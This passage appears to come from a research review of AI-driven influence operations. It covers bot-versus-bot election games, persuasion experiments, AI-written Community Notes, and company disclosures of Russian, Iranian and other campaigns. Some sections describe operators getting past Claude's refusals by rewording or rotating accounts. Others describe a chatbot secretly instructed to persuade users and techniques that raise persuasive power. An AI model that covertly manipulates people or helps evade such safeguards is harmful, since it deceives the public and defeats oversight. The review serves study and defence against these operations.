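The organisers concluded that the bots had changed the result, but the published accounts describe only one re-run, and language models behave differently from run to run. If every vote were a coin toss, two elections with the same posts would differ by at least 1.78 points about one time in nine. Simulated citizens with firm loyalties would reduce this variation, while citizens who influence one another could increase it. Several runs with the bots and several without would settle whether the bots changed the result, as IO Factory's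 13 pairs did for its campaigns.

Both candidates had bots whose effects partly cancelled out, so the swing, if real, is the net effect of removing both sides' bots. One side's bots, without opposition, might have moved far more than 71 votes.

No team had the job of detecting or removing bots. Rival teams opposed each other by posting more, so the game was a contest between two attacking sides. The bots' coordination was often crude. UNSW describes one team in which, when a bot posted, the other 39 would like the post within minutes, enough to push it to the top of the trending page. Detectors of synchronised activity are designed to find this pattern. The game can't show whether defence keeps up with attack unless it has a defensive phase. Vassar and colleagues propose adding one, in which players would earn credit for finding and neutralising rival bots.

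The published team counts differ. Vassar and colleagues and Open Forum both give 108 teams from 18 universities. UNSW's report on the final says more than 100 teams registered, and UNSW's account of the tactics says more than 75 took part. Probably 108 teams signed up and more than 75 stayed active, but none of the sources says so, and Vassar and colleagues attribute the 7 million posts to all 108.

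The scoring also shaped what the teams did. A team earned points when citizens changed their views after seeing its posts, but also for likes and re-shares. In seven of the 44 strategy descriptions they gave afterwards, students said they had abandoned subtler plans for spam because posting in volume earned more points. Real platforms reward engagement too, but operators who flood them risk losing their accounts, a risk these players did not face.

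The game was meant to teach students to recognise manipulation. In surveys before and after the game, their confidence in spotting bots did not change, but they felt less guilty about spreading misinformation afterwards. Only 83 students answered the second survey, compared with 256 for the first.

### How far simulated people resemble real ones

Average opinion in a simulated population can shift without any campaign. Nasim and Fay ran simulations for each of their eight claims without campaign messages. Average opinion still moved 0.15 points towards rejecting the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and 0.15 points towards accepting that vaccination has reduced child deaths. This drift accounted for about two fifths of the total change in the contest over MMR. Without a matched run that left out the campaigns, a researcher would have attributed the entire change to them.

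The agents also came to agree with each other more. The variance of their opinions fell by 29–45% in the runs without campaigns, whichever way the average moved. Nasim and Fay cite DEBATE, a benchmark that compares group discussions among people with discussions among language models playing people, on more than 100 topics. The models differed systematically from people, including by converging too much. In the Telegram experiment, too, the channels played by language models were far more alike than real ones.

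Simulated agents may not disagree unless researchers build disagreement in. In a pilot, Nasim and Fay let their agents choose their own opening opinions, and every agent hedged, with a score of exactly 0. The researchers had to assign each agent an attitude to create disagreement.

The campaign models can be unrealistic too. When Nasim and Fay checked which side each message took, 97% of those from the model assigned to blame autism on the MMR vaccine argued that the vaccine was not to blame. The model assigned to deny the benefits of vaccination supported them in 58% of its messages. Misinformation appeared to lose partly because the models refused to write it, and a real operator would respond by switching models. On the three contested claims, where both sides mostly argued as instructed, the campaigns pulled opinion in opposite directions.

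These biases don't all favour the same side. A population that drifts towards the scientific consensus makes a defender's work look easier than it is, at least on questions with a settled answer in the model's training data. The data contain nothing about Marlbeck's water, so a simulated resident would have no such pull towards the truth. Excessive agreement could help whichever side gets ahead first. Subtracting a matched run removes the drift but doesn't correct for how strongly agents respond to messages. If simulated people are twice as easy to persuade as real ones, the measured effect of a campaign will still be about double the real one.

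Nasim and Fay accordingly treat their agents as an artificial society to study for its own sake, not as substitutes for people. Simulated voters can reveal a flaw in an experiment's design or show that a result depends on an assumption, as the timing test did. They can also show that something is possible in principle, such as coordination without human direction. But the size of the 1.78-point swing and of IO Factory's lifts depends on how readily voters change their minds. Researchers could calibrate this by giving simulated people the same messages as participants in a persuasion experiment and comparing the changes in opinion, including how much they vary from person to person. Even if a simulation matched those results, its election forecasts wouldn't deserve much weight until it also predicted the results for a different set of messages.

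## Experiments with human readers

Experiments with real participants can measure how easily people change their minds, which researchers have to assume when they simulate a platform. These experiments can also test whether people notice they are dealing with a machine, and whether a correction from another machine undoes its influence.

### Recognising a machine

People who read a single text can seldom tell whether a model wrote it. For *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth and colleagues had 1,054 people make 2,318 judgements of news items. Ratings of human and machine texts differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small. Participants found text from models with 7 billion parameters no easier to recognise than text from the much larger GPT-4o.

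Readers did somewhat better in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026). They labelled 43.0% of AI-altered posts as AI, but only about 22% of human-written posts, so their judgements contained some information. The 43.0% cannot be compared directly with a coin toss because readers could also answer "don't know". Their judgements would still be too unreliable to act on, because if a tenth of all posts were AI-altered, fewer than one in five of the posts they labelled as AI would be AI-altered.

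Talking with a machine gives people more evidence, but they may not use it well. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), Yan, Jin and colleagues placed undisclosed AI agents in three-member groups that solved problems together by text chat. Afterwards, 786 participants judged whether their teammates were human or AI. They labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of the human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who knew more about AI did no better. A statistical model fitted to the chats could accurately separate agents from people, so the chats did contain useful clues. Participants relied on other signs, such as quick or scripted-sounding replies, which had little to do with who was human.

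*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) found, by contrast, that people could pick out the AI agents after timed group discussions. The agents wrote much longer messages than the humans, which may have given them away. The participants were also taking part in a Turing test, so unlike someone scrolling past the Marlbeck post, they had a reason to look for machines.

Training has helped readers only a little. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment with GPT-3, a model from 2020, in which training raised accuracy to only about 55%. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) describes earlier work in which the only training that helped significantly was showing people examples. Experience may matter more than a short lesson, since people who use language models for writing every day can recognise machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

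The benefit of practice may also fade. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when readers increasingly called everything fake. But the 1,054 participants averaged only 2.2 judgements each, so at most 43 of them can have judged 30 texts. In the companion study of 504 people, Loth and colleagues found that the ability to recognise fake news dropped by 10.2 percentage points with sustained exposure, and that greater suspicion did not make people more accurate.

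Unreliable human reports can still be useful to a platform. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) describes a five-day experiment on a social media platform where bots had learned by trial and error to influence participants. Combining participants' reports of suspected bots with a detector's predictions detected bots better than either did alone.

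### Persuasion in conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

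A conversation with GPT-4.5 was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, moving readers by about 10.5 points compared with about 7. The Marlbeck post has only 21 words, so its effect could be even smaller.

The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was just asked to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear about AI persuasion, added only 0.4 points. How a company trains its model mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, whereas the researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6.

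Operators don't need the largest models, either. The researchers had a small open model draft at least 12 versions of each reply, and trained a second model to predict which would be most persuasive and choose that one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 29.7% of claims inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The total number of claims, true or false, was a better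 predictor of persuasion.

In a second project, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
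|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Much of the AI's lead came from the speed and length of its replies. It wrote an average of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A covert operator would have to give up much of this advantage, because an account that has to pass as a Marlbeck parent can't answer every comment within a second with 294 words of evidence.

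Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

These effects fade, but not completely. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Among participants in the 2026 project who answered a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

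### What happens in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. In 2025 they could leave after two exchanges but stayed for an average of seven, so the conversations held their attention once they had begun. Outside a study, an operator first has to get people to start a conversation.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants kept the unmodified chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

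Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On average, covertly persuading every user therefore had about the same effect as an open conversation with one user in ten would have had. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation moved 21% of votes and the covert campaign moved about 1%, which could have been chance.

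The covert campaign failed partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open campaign. Participants with more opportunities to discuss basic income did so more often but were no more persuaded.

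The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately but measured the effect of some covert arguments weeks later. Among participants whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert argument in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

Even this mild campaign made participants slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

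A chatbot has to wait for a relevant conversation, whereas a social media account can post about lead in the water at any time. But social media users can scroll past a post, while participants have to read the 200-word message, so the 7-point effect of a single message is probably well above what the same text would achieve in a feed.

### Warnings given in advance

A brief warning can make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a model instructed to change their minds, some participants read that AI models can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the shift in their opinions by 48.1% and did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

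The estimate of "about half" is imprecise. Pooling the same results in points instead of percentages gives a reduction of 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. The average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, so that is a reduction of only a quarter. The estimates probably differ because the size of the shift varied greatly between topics and the two methods weight topics differently. The warning helped under both methods.

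In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the model would argue, but this made no significant difference. Platforms and schools can therefore give a general warning without knowing what an operator wants people to believe.

Telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them reduces its influence more than telling them that it is AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing the intent reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, and participants thought of more counter-arguments. The 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Disclosing the intent also made people think less of the campaign behind the chatbot. An honest campaign would therefore be worse off for disclosing its intent, and a covert one would leave the disclosure out.

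Another kind of advance warning, called prebunking, shows people weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise it later. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which prebunking improved their ability to tell reliable content from unreliable. In five other studies, however, learning to spot emotional manipulation helped people judge what was true only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and articles, so it may not apply to a conversation in which helpful and manipulative replies alternate.

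### The same model on both sides

AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In an experiment that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in *Science* in 2024, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still present two months later. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials of such conversations, where belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, slightly more than the effect they found for open conversation about basic income.

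That result leaves open whether models can persuade people more easily of the truth or can argue them into anything. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue either for it or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

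| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as persuasive when promoting the theory as when arguing against it, unless it had to be truthful. The three newer models were more persuasive in both directions, and neither direction was consistently stronger. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when researchers told it to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points.

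The instruction to be truthful removed almost two-thirds of the attacker's effect and little, if any, of the defender's. Few true facts support a baseless theory, whereas most political positions have some in their favour, so this result need not conflict with the finding that false claims did not make models more persuasive about politics. The truthful attacker could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Fact-checkers would find this hard to counter because every claim could be true.

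Corrections worked well in the first experiment. After the model had argued for a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and another conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. This is close to the best case for a responder, because every misled participant received the correction immediately and learned where the false claims had come from. People who had believed the Marlbeck rumour for a week would first have to agree to talk to a chatbot about it, so the responder has the same problem reaching people as the attacker.

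The defender had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to share. In the experiment with the four newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. When models argued against the theory, the proportion of participants who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by only 8.8 and 8.5 points respectively, and either rise could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about what they endorse in public than about what they privately believe. This would slow rumours that depend on real people to spread them more than rumours that an operator can repeat from its own accounts.

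### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes, a system on X, lets volunteers propose short corrections to posts and rate one another's proposals. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but people still do the rating.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one of these AI writers and ran it for three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Right-leaning raters scored the two almost equally.

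X nevertheless displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. AI writers could respond to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Late notes collect fewer ratings, and X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, 0.21 to 0.18.

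Of the raters who criticised AI notes, 36.6% called them unnecessary, compared with 25.7% of those who criticised human notes. The AI writer sometimes corrected jokes, satire and opinions as though they were factual claims.

AI notes have since become faster and far more common. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the system they run for X. Its main AI writer searches the web and X, drafts several notes, and discards those that other models predict raters will reject. It also deletes published proposals that receive poor early ratings. In June 2026, this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed. When it and another writer proposed notes on the same post, it was first 60% of the time. The number of notes displayed each day grew 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

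A different attempt to combine people and AI was much less successful. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examined collaborative notes, which AI revises in response to people's feedback. Only 1.8% of them earned a helpful rating, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The collaborative notes also attracted fewer raters, although about three-quarters of the posts they covered had no other kind of note.

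Even the fastest writer depends on users to flag posts. X sorts these posts into four lists by how strongly users have signalled that a post needs a note. A post can enter the largest list after a single sign of doubt, such as a user asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a claim is true. Half the posts on that list were more than three hours old when they arrived, though a tenth arrived within nine minutes. Raters then have to agree on a note, and they approved notes on only about 8–11% of the posts from these lists for which the main AI writer had proposed one. A note about Marlbeck's water could easily fail to appear on the first evening.

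A helpful rating shows that people approve of a note, not that it changed anyone's beliefs. The evidence on how notes affect the spread of posts is better. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, though the study was not specifically about AI-written notes.

### A game with chatbots for everyone

In most of these experiments, researchers decide how the AI will behave, but *Sword and Shield* (Lim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) let participants decide. The researchers adapted the party game Werewolf into an online forum where 25 people in Singapore played in five groups. Each group had three ordinary users, a moderator whose role everyone knew, and a secret "disinformer" who had to spread false content and win support for an assigned view. Every player had a chatbot without the usual safeguards. After each of four rounds, the group voted on who the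 disinformer was.

The disinformer alone received the most votes in five of the 20 rounds and tied for the most in one. Picking at random from the four players other than the moderator would also have been right about five times. Some of the failures were unrelated to AI. One group agreed to take turns accusing different players so that everyone would earn some of the prize money, and in another, an ordinary user kept claiming to be the disinformer.

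The disinformers used the chatbot in different ways. One posted its answers with little editing, and the other players soon noticed that they were off topic. Another asked for claims that were only slightly wrong and posted little else, and the group never voted that player out. A third mixed machine-written facts with friendly, invented stories about past jobs, and largely escaped suspicion after the first round.

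Three defending players pasted the forum discussion into the chatbot and asked who the disinformer was, but its suggestions rarely matched their eventual votes. It was more useful for checking a specific claim. One player asked whether something the disinformer had written was accurate, and used the chatbot's answer, "No", to turn the group against the disinformer. Every group had chatbots on both sides, so the game cannot show whether the disinformers would have done better or worse if nobody had a chatbot.

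## Real influence operations and how they were found

Companies, journalists and researchers have exposed dozens of real influence operations that used AI. Some came to light through an AI company's records of its customers' requests. Others surfaced through leaked documents, or because somebody investigated an odd email they received. The way an operation is found limits what anyone can learn about it. For example, an AI company that can read operators' requests can't track the content once they publish it.

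### Two operations behind false fronts

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns whose operators used ChatGPT, one run from Russia and one from Iran.

OpenAI named the Russian operation Dark Clark after "Mia Clark", the invented head of a Social Research Center that supposedly studied relations between India and Latin America. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), the operators used the Clark persona to hire real researchers, pay them and direct their work. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI believes the researchers did not know they were working for Russians.

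The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. In Peru, the operators posed as Lima's education authority and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet reported that at least one school did so. The Polish press then covered the story, and NPR reports that a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

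Another of the group's fakes resembles the Marlbeck rumour. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* that the group released a fake recording of an employee at Bolivia's state water company during protests in May 2026. In it, the supposed employee claimed that the government was about to shut off the water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

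The operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for audio recordings and forge "leaked" documents, but mostly to write reports to an unnamed superior. In these reports they discussed wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the group controlled the research centre. They also claimed credit for events in which they had played no part, so OpenAI looked for outside traces of each claimed success, such as news stories, fact-checks and official denials. The earliest dated trace in the published accounts is a fact-check from March 2026, seven months before the disclosure.

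The Iranian operators relied on ChatGPT more directly. They used it to polish their long English articles about the US–Iran war and to draft the emails in which seven invented journalists offered the articles to editors. This campaign, described earlier, placed nearly 100 articles, while its social media comments drew little attention. Not all of the articles had to get past an editor. NPR cites a finding that the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, but another of the seven posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site, where anyone can publish without review. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a company for hire but couldn't identify the company.

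### What the impact scale measures

OpenAI graded both operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. In outline, with OpenAI's own cases as examples, they are:

| Category | How far the campaign has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no sign of spreading further | False claims on X that ChatGPT users' data had leaked |
| Two | Several platforms, but no real audience | The Iranian operation's comments |
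| Three | Several platforms, with signs of real audiences | The Burke Institute |
| Four | News media outside the operation | The Iranian operation's articles |
| Five | Prominent people repeat it or respond to it | Dark Clark |
| Six | A change of policy, other concrete action or a call for violence | None |

Dark Clark is the first operation that OpenAI has placed in Category Five. The company had exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Johnson reports that few of them rose above Category Two.

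A campaign's grade depends on the furthest point it reached, so a single event can determine it. NPR attributes Dark Clark's rating to one politician's public response. A post that millions of people see on one platform can rank below a story that few people read but one politician mentions. The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but regards the campaigns' effect on public opinion as an open question.

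OpenAI wrote that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The evidence for this is good in the Russian case. In 2020, another Russian operation posed as an independent news outlet and recruited unwitting freelance writers, much as the Social Research Center recruited researchers. The comparison is weaker for the Iranian operation. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

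OpenAI's judgement also rests only on the activity it could see in ChatGPT. The operators may have made more of their material with other companies' models. *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that a Russian operation OpenAI had exposed a year earlier was trying to use OpenAI's models again, and had also used other companies' tools to make videos.

Text detectors would have been little help against the Social Research Center, as with the Burke Institute, because people wrote much of its output and the research may well have been accurate. An authorship detector might have flagged the Iranian articles, but it might also have flagged polished articles by honest writers.

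### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models. Anthropic banned the accounts between December 2025 and August 2026. The first column of the table follows the report's attributions.

| Who ran it | What Claude did | How Anthropic found it | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
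| Russian media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, staff contracts, forged government documents | Tip from outside investigators | Four |
| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Own investigation | Two |
| Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts, rewritten news | Own detection systems | Two |
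| People working for Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Own detection systems | None given |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, posts in six languages | Own investigation | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh | Invented news for videos | Own investigation | Three |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation of an activist, profiles of people in Iran | Own investigation | Two |
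| One person in Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | Tip from OpenAI | One |
| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports, testimony for the United Nations, profiles of politicians | Own investigation | Three |

In most of these cases, people decided what the campaign should say, and Claude turned it into finished material or did administrative work. An AI company may learn more from an operation's paperwork than from its posts. The operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Chinese operators whom OpenAI described in June 2026 also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

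Older signs of coordination exposed the French agency's network. It registered its websites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted them together, although each claimed to be an independent local newsroom. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Even the simplest coordination detector should catch that. Anthropic says it stopped the network before the sites had built a real audience. By then, they had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

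The MEK case comes closest to the experiments on persuasion in conversation. An operator had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to learn his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts from a copy of his account. Anthropic believes the contacts didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operation also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 of them at once. This is a tiny audience, but a message from a trusted friend is probably more persuasive than a stranger's post, and the Breakout Scale doesn't account for that.

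Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The exceptions were pieces that state media distributed. Russian television broadcast text from Claude, though a Telegram post that Anthropic matched word for word to Claude's output had only about 2,000 views.

The grades are not entirely consistent. Anthropic placed the Malaysian operation in Category Two because it used several platforms without breaking out into real communities. It placed the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, although it also found no evidence that the content had reached a wider audience. A one-category difference between operations may therefore reflect inconsistent use of the scale.

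Claude refused some requests, but refusals seldom ended an operation. When Claude would not name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The Malaysian platform's developers negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform. Bans were more effective, but the Bangladeshi operator had rotated through 29 accounts, and Anthropic expects him or his associates to try again.

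In an earlier case, the model made more of the decisions. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a commercial service that ran more than 100 political personas for paying clients. Claude wrote for them and also decided how each account should engage with other people's posts. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* describes a structured record of each persona's activity and changing political position, which kept the persona consistent across platforms and languages. The personas often used humour or sarcasm when accused of being bots. Anthropic's researchers thought this slow approach was harder to detect than a burst of viral posts and might be more effective. The service had some features of a malicious AI swarm, such as lasting identities, but people set its goals.

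### Exposure without a company's logs

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. The documents appeared to show the company using generative AI to mine social media profiles and create personas that adapt to their audience. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that GoLaxy had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

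The documents are evidence of what GoLaxy was building and wanted to sell, but the evidence that it used these tools is much weaker. The company allegedly deployed its personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and to answer critics of Hong Kong's national security law, but the published accounts identify no audience that they reached. A profile of a politician doesn't show that anyone tried to influence that politician. Axios could not verify the documents, which the researchers had not released, and GoLaxy denied the claims.

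The leaked papers mention an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its well-known model of that kind in January 2025, a year after Taiwan's election. Anything GoLaxy did during that election therefore relied on older technology, so the leak can't show how well personas built on the newer model work.

Documents can also lead investigators to a company's logs. Lautman reports that in July 2026, the research group All Eyes on Wagner found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions in the papers of Politology, a Russian influence network active in Africa and Latin America. The group also gave Anthropic the tip about the operator in the Central African Republic, and Anthropic then linked that operator to Politology. OpenAI found hints that Dark Clark was also connected to Politology but could not confirm the connection.

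An authorship detector helped expose The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous American news site that published 94 articles in less than four months after its launch on 29 December 2025. One of its "reporters" emailed a man named Calvin to request an interview. He found the questions loaded and forwarded the message to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit. Johnston wrote in Model Republic that the detector Pangram classified the email as fully machine-written and that the reporter almost certainly did not exist. The Tom's Hardware article *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that a scan of the site's archive classified 69% of the articles as entirely machine-generated. It also describes an automated system that drafted and reviewed stories and sent bots to collect quotations from real people.

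Pangram's verdict was persuasive here because other evidence supported it. The site had no named editors or bylines, and its supposed reporter used a generic address. The detector provided evidence about who or what wrote the text, but not about who paid for it. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, calls the site's apparent links to OpenAI circumstantial.

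Investigators can sometimes identify an influence operation without examining its text. Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) identified an Israeli company's work in Angola from the company's digital infrastructure. The company trained government employees there and had them launch a supervised influence operation.

### A fake video and the chatbots that repeated it

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably generated by AI appeared on X and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. The group had made a similar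 accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a second failure. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, found Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeating the accusation. Google's AI Overview, which appears above search results, also repeated it and cited pages that did not mention the matter. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards the month before.

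NewsGuard asked the chatbots whether Talarico had been accused. A bare "yes" would have been literally true, since the video did accuse him. The failure was repeating the accusation without making clear that it was false. Nobody has reported how many voters received such an answer, so the harm is hard to compare with the harm from the video.

Researchers call the underlying problem a data void, which occurs when people search for something that reliable sources have not yet covered. Detectors that retrieve evidence have the same weakness with local rumours and breaking news. A chatbot may make the problem worse by turning one dubious source into a confident answer. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that chatbots warn users when information is scarce or thinly sourced, as many search engines do.

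Storm-1516 may not have been aiming at the chatbots, but other operators apparently are. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a network of fake local news sites covering 14 US states. The researchers who found it believe its purpose is to get chatbots to favour particular candidates. If that works, an operator needs no human readers, and measures such as likes and followers would miss the campaign's main effect.

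The Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, tested chatbots more systematically between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers gave six chatbots well-known false claims about American elections, such as that voting machines were rigged. All six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual errors.

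This seems to conflict with the Talarico case, but the claims differed in age. Fact-checkers have been rebutting stories about rigged voting machines for years, so the chatbots had many rebuttals to draw on, while the accusation against Talarico was one day old. A test that uses only familiar falsehoods will overstate how well a chatbot handles a new one.

The Brennan Center asked AI tools to create deceptive election images, audio and video. Every tool produced convincing fakes, including a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The researchers then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves.

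The chatbots failed again in a follow-up test, after a California law began requiring companies to attach information about an image's origin and to offer free detection tools. The test didn't cover those tools, so it doesn't show whether they work. But a voter who doubts a picture may well ask a chatbot first, and a chatbot that doesn't check for a watermark or a record of origin can only guess from the picture's appearance.

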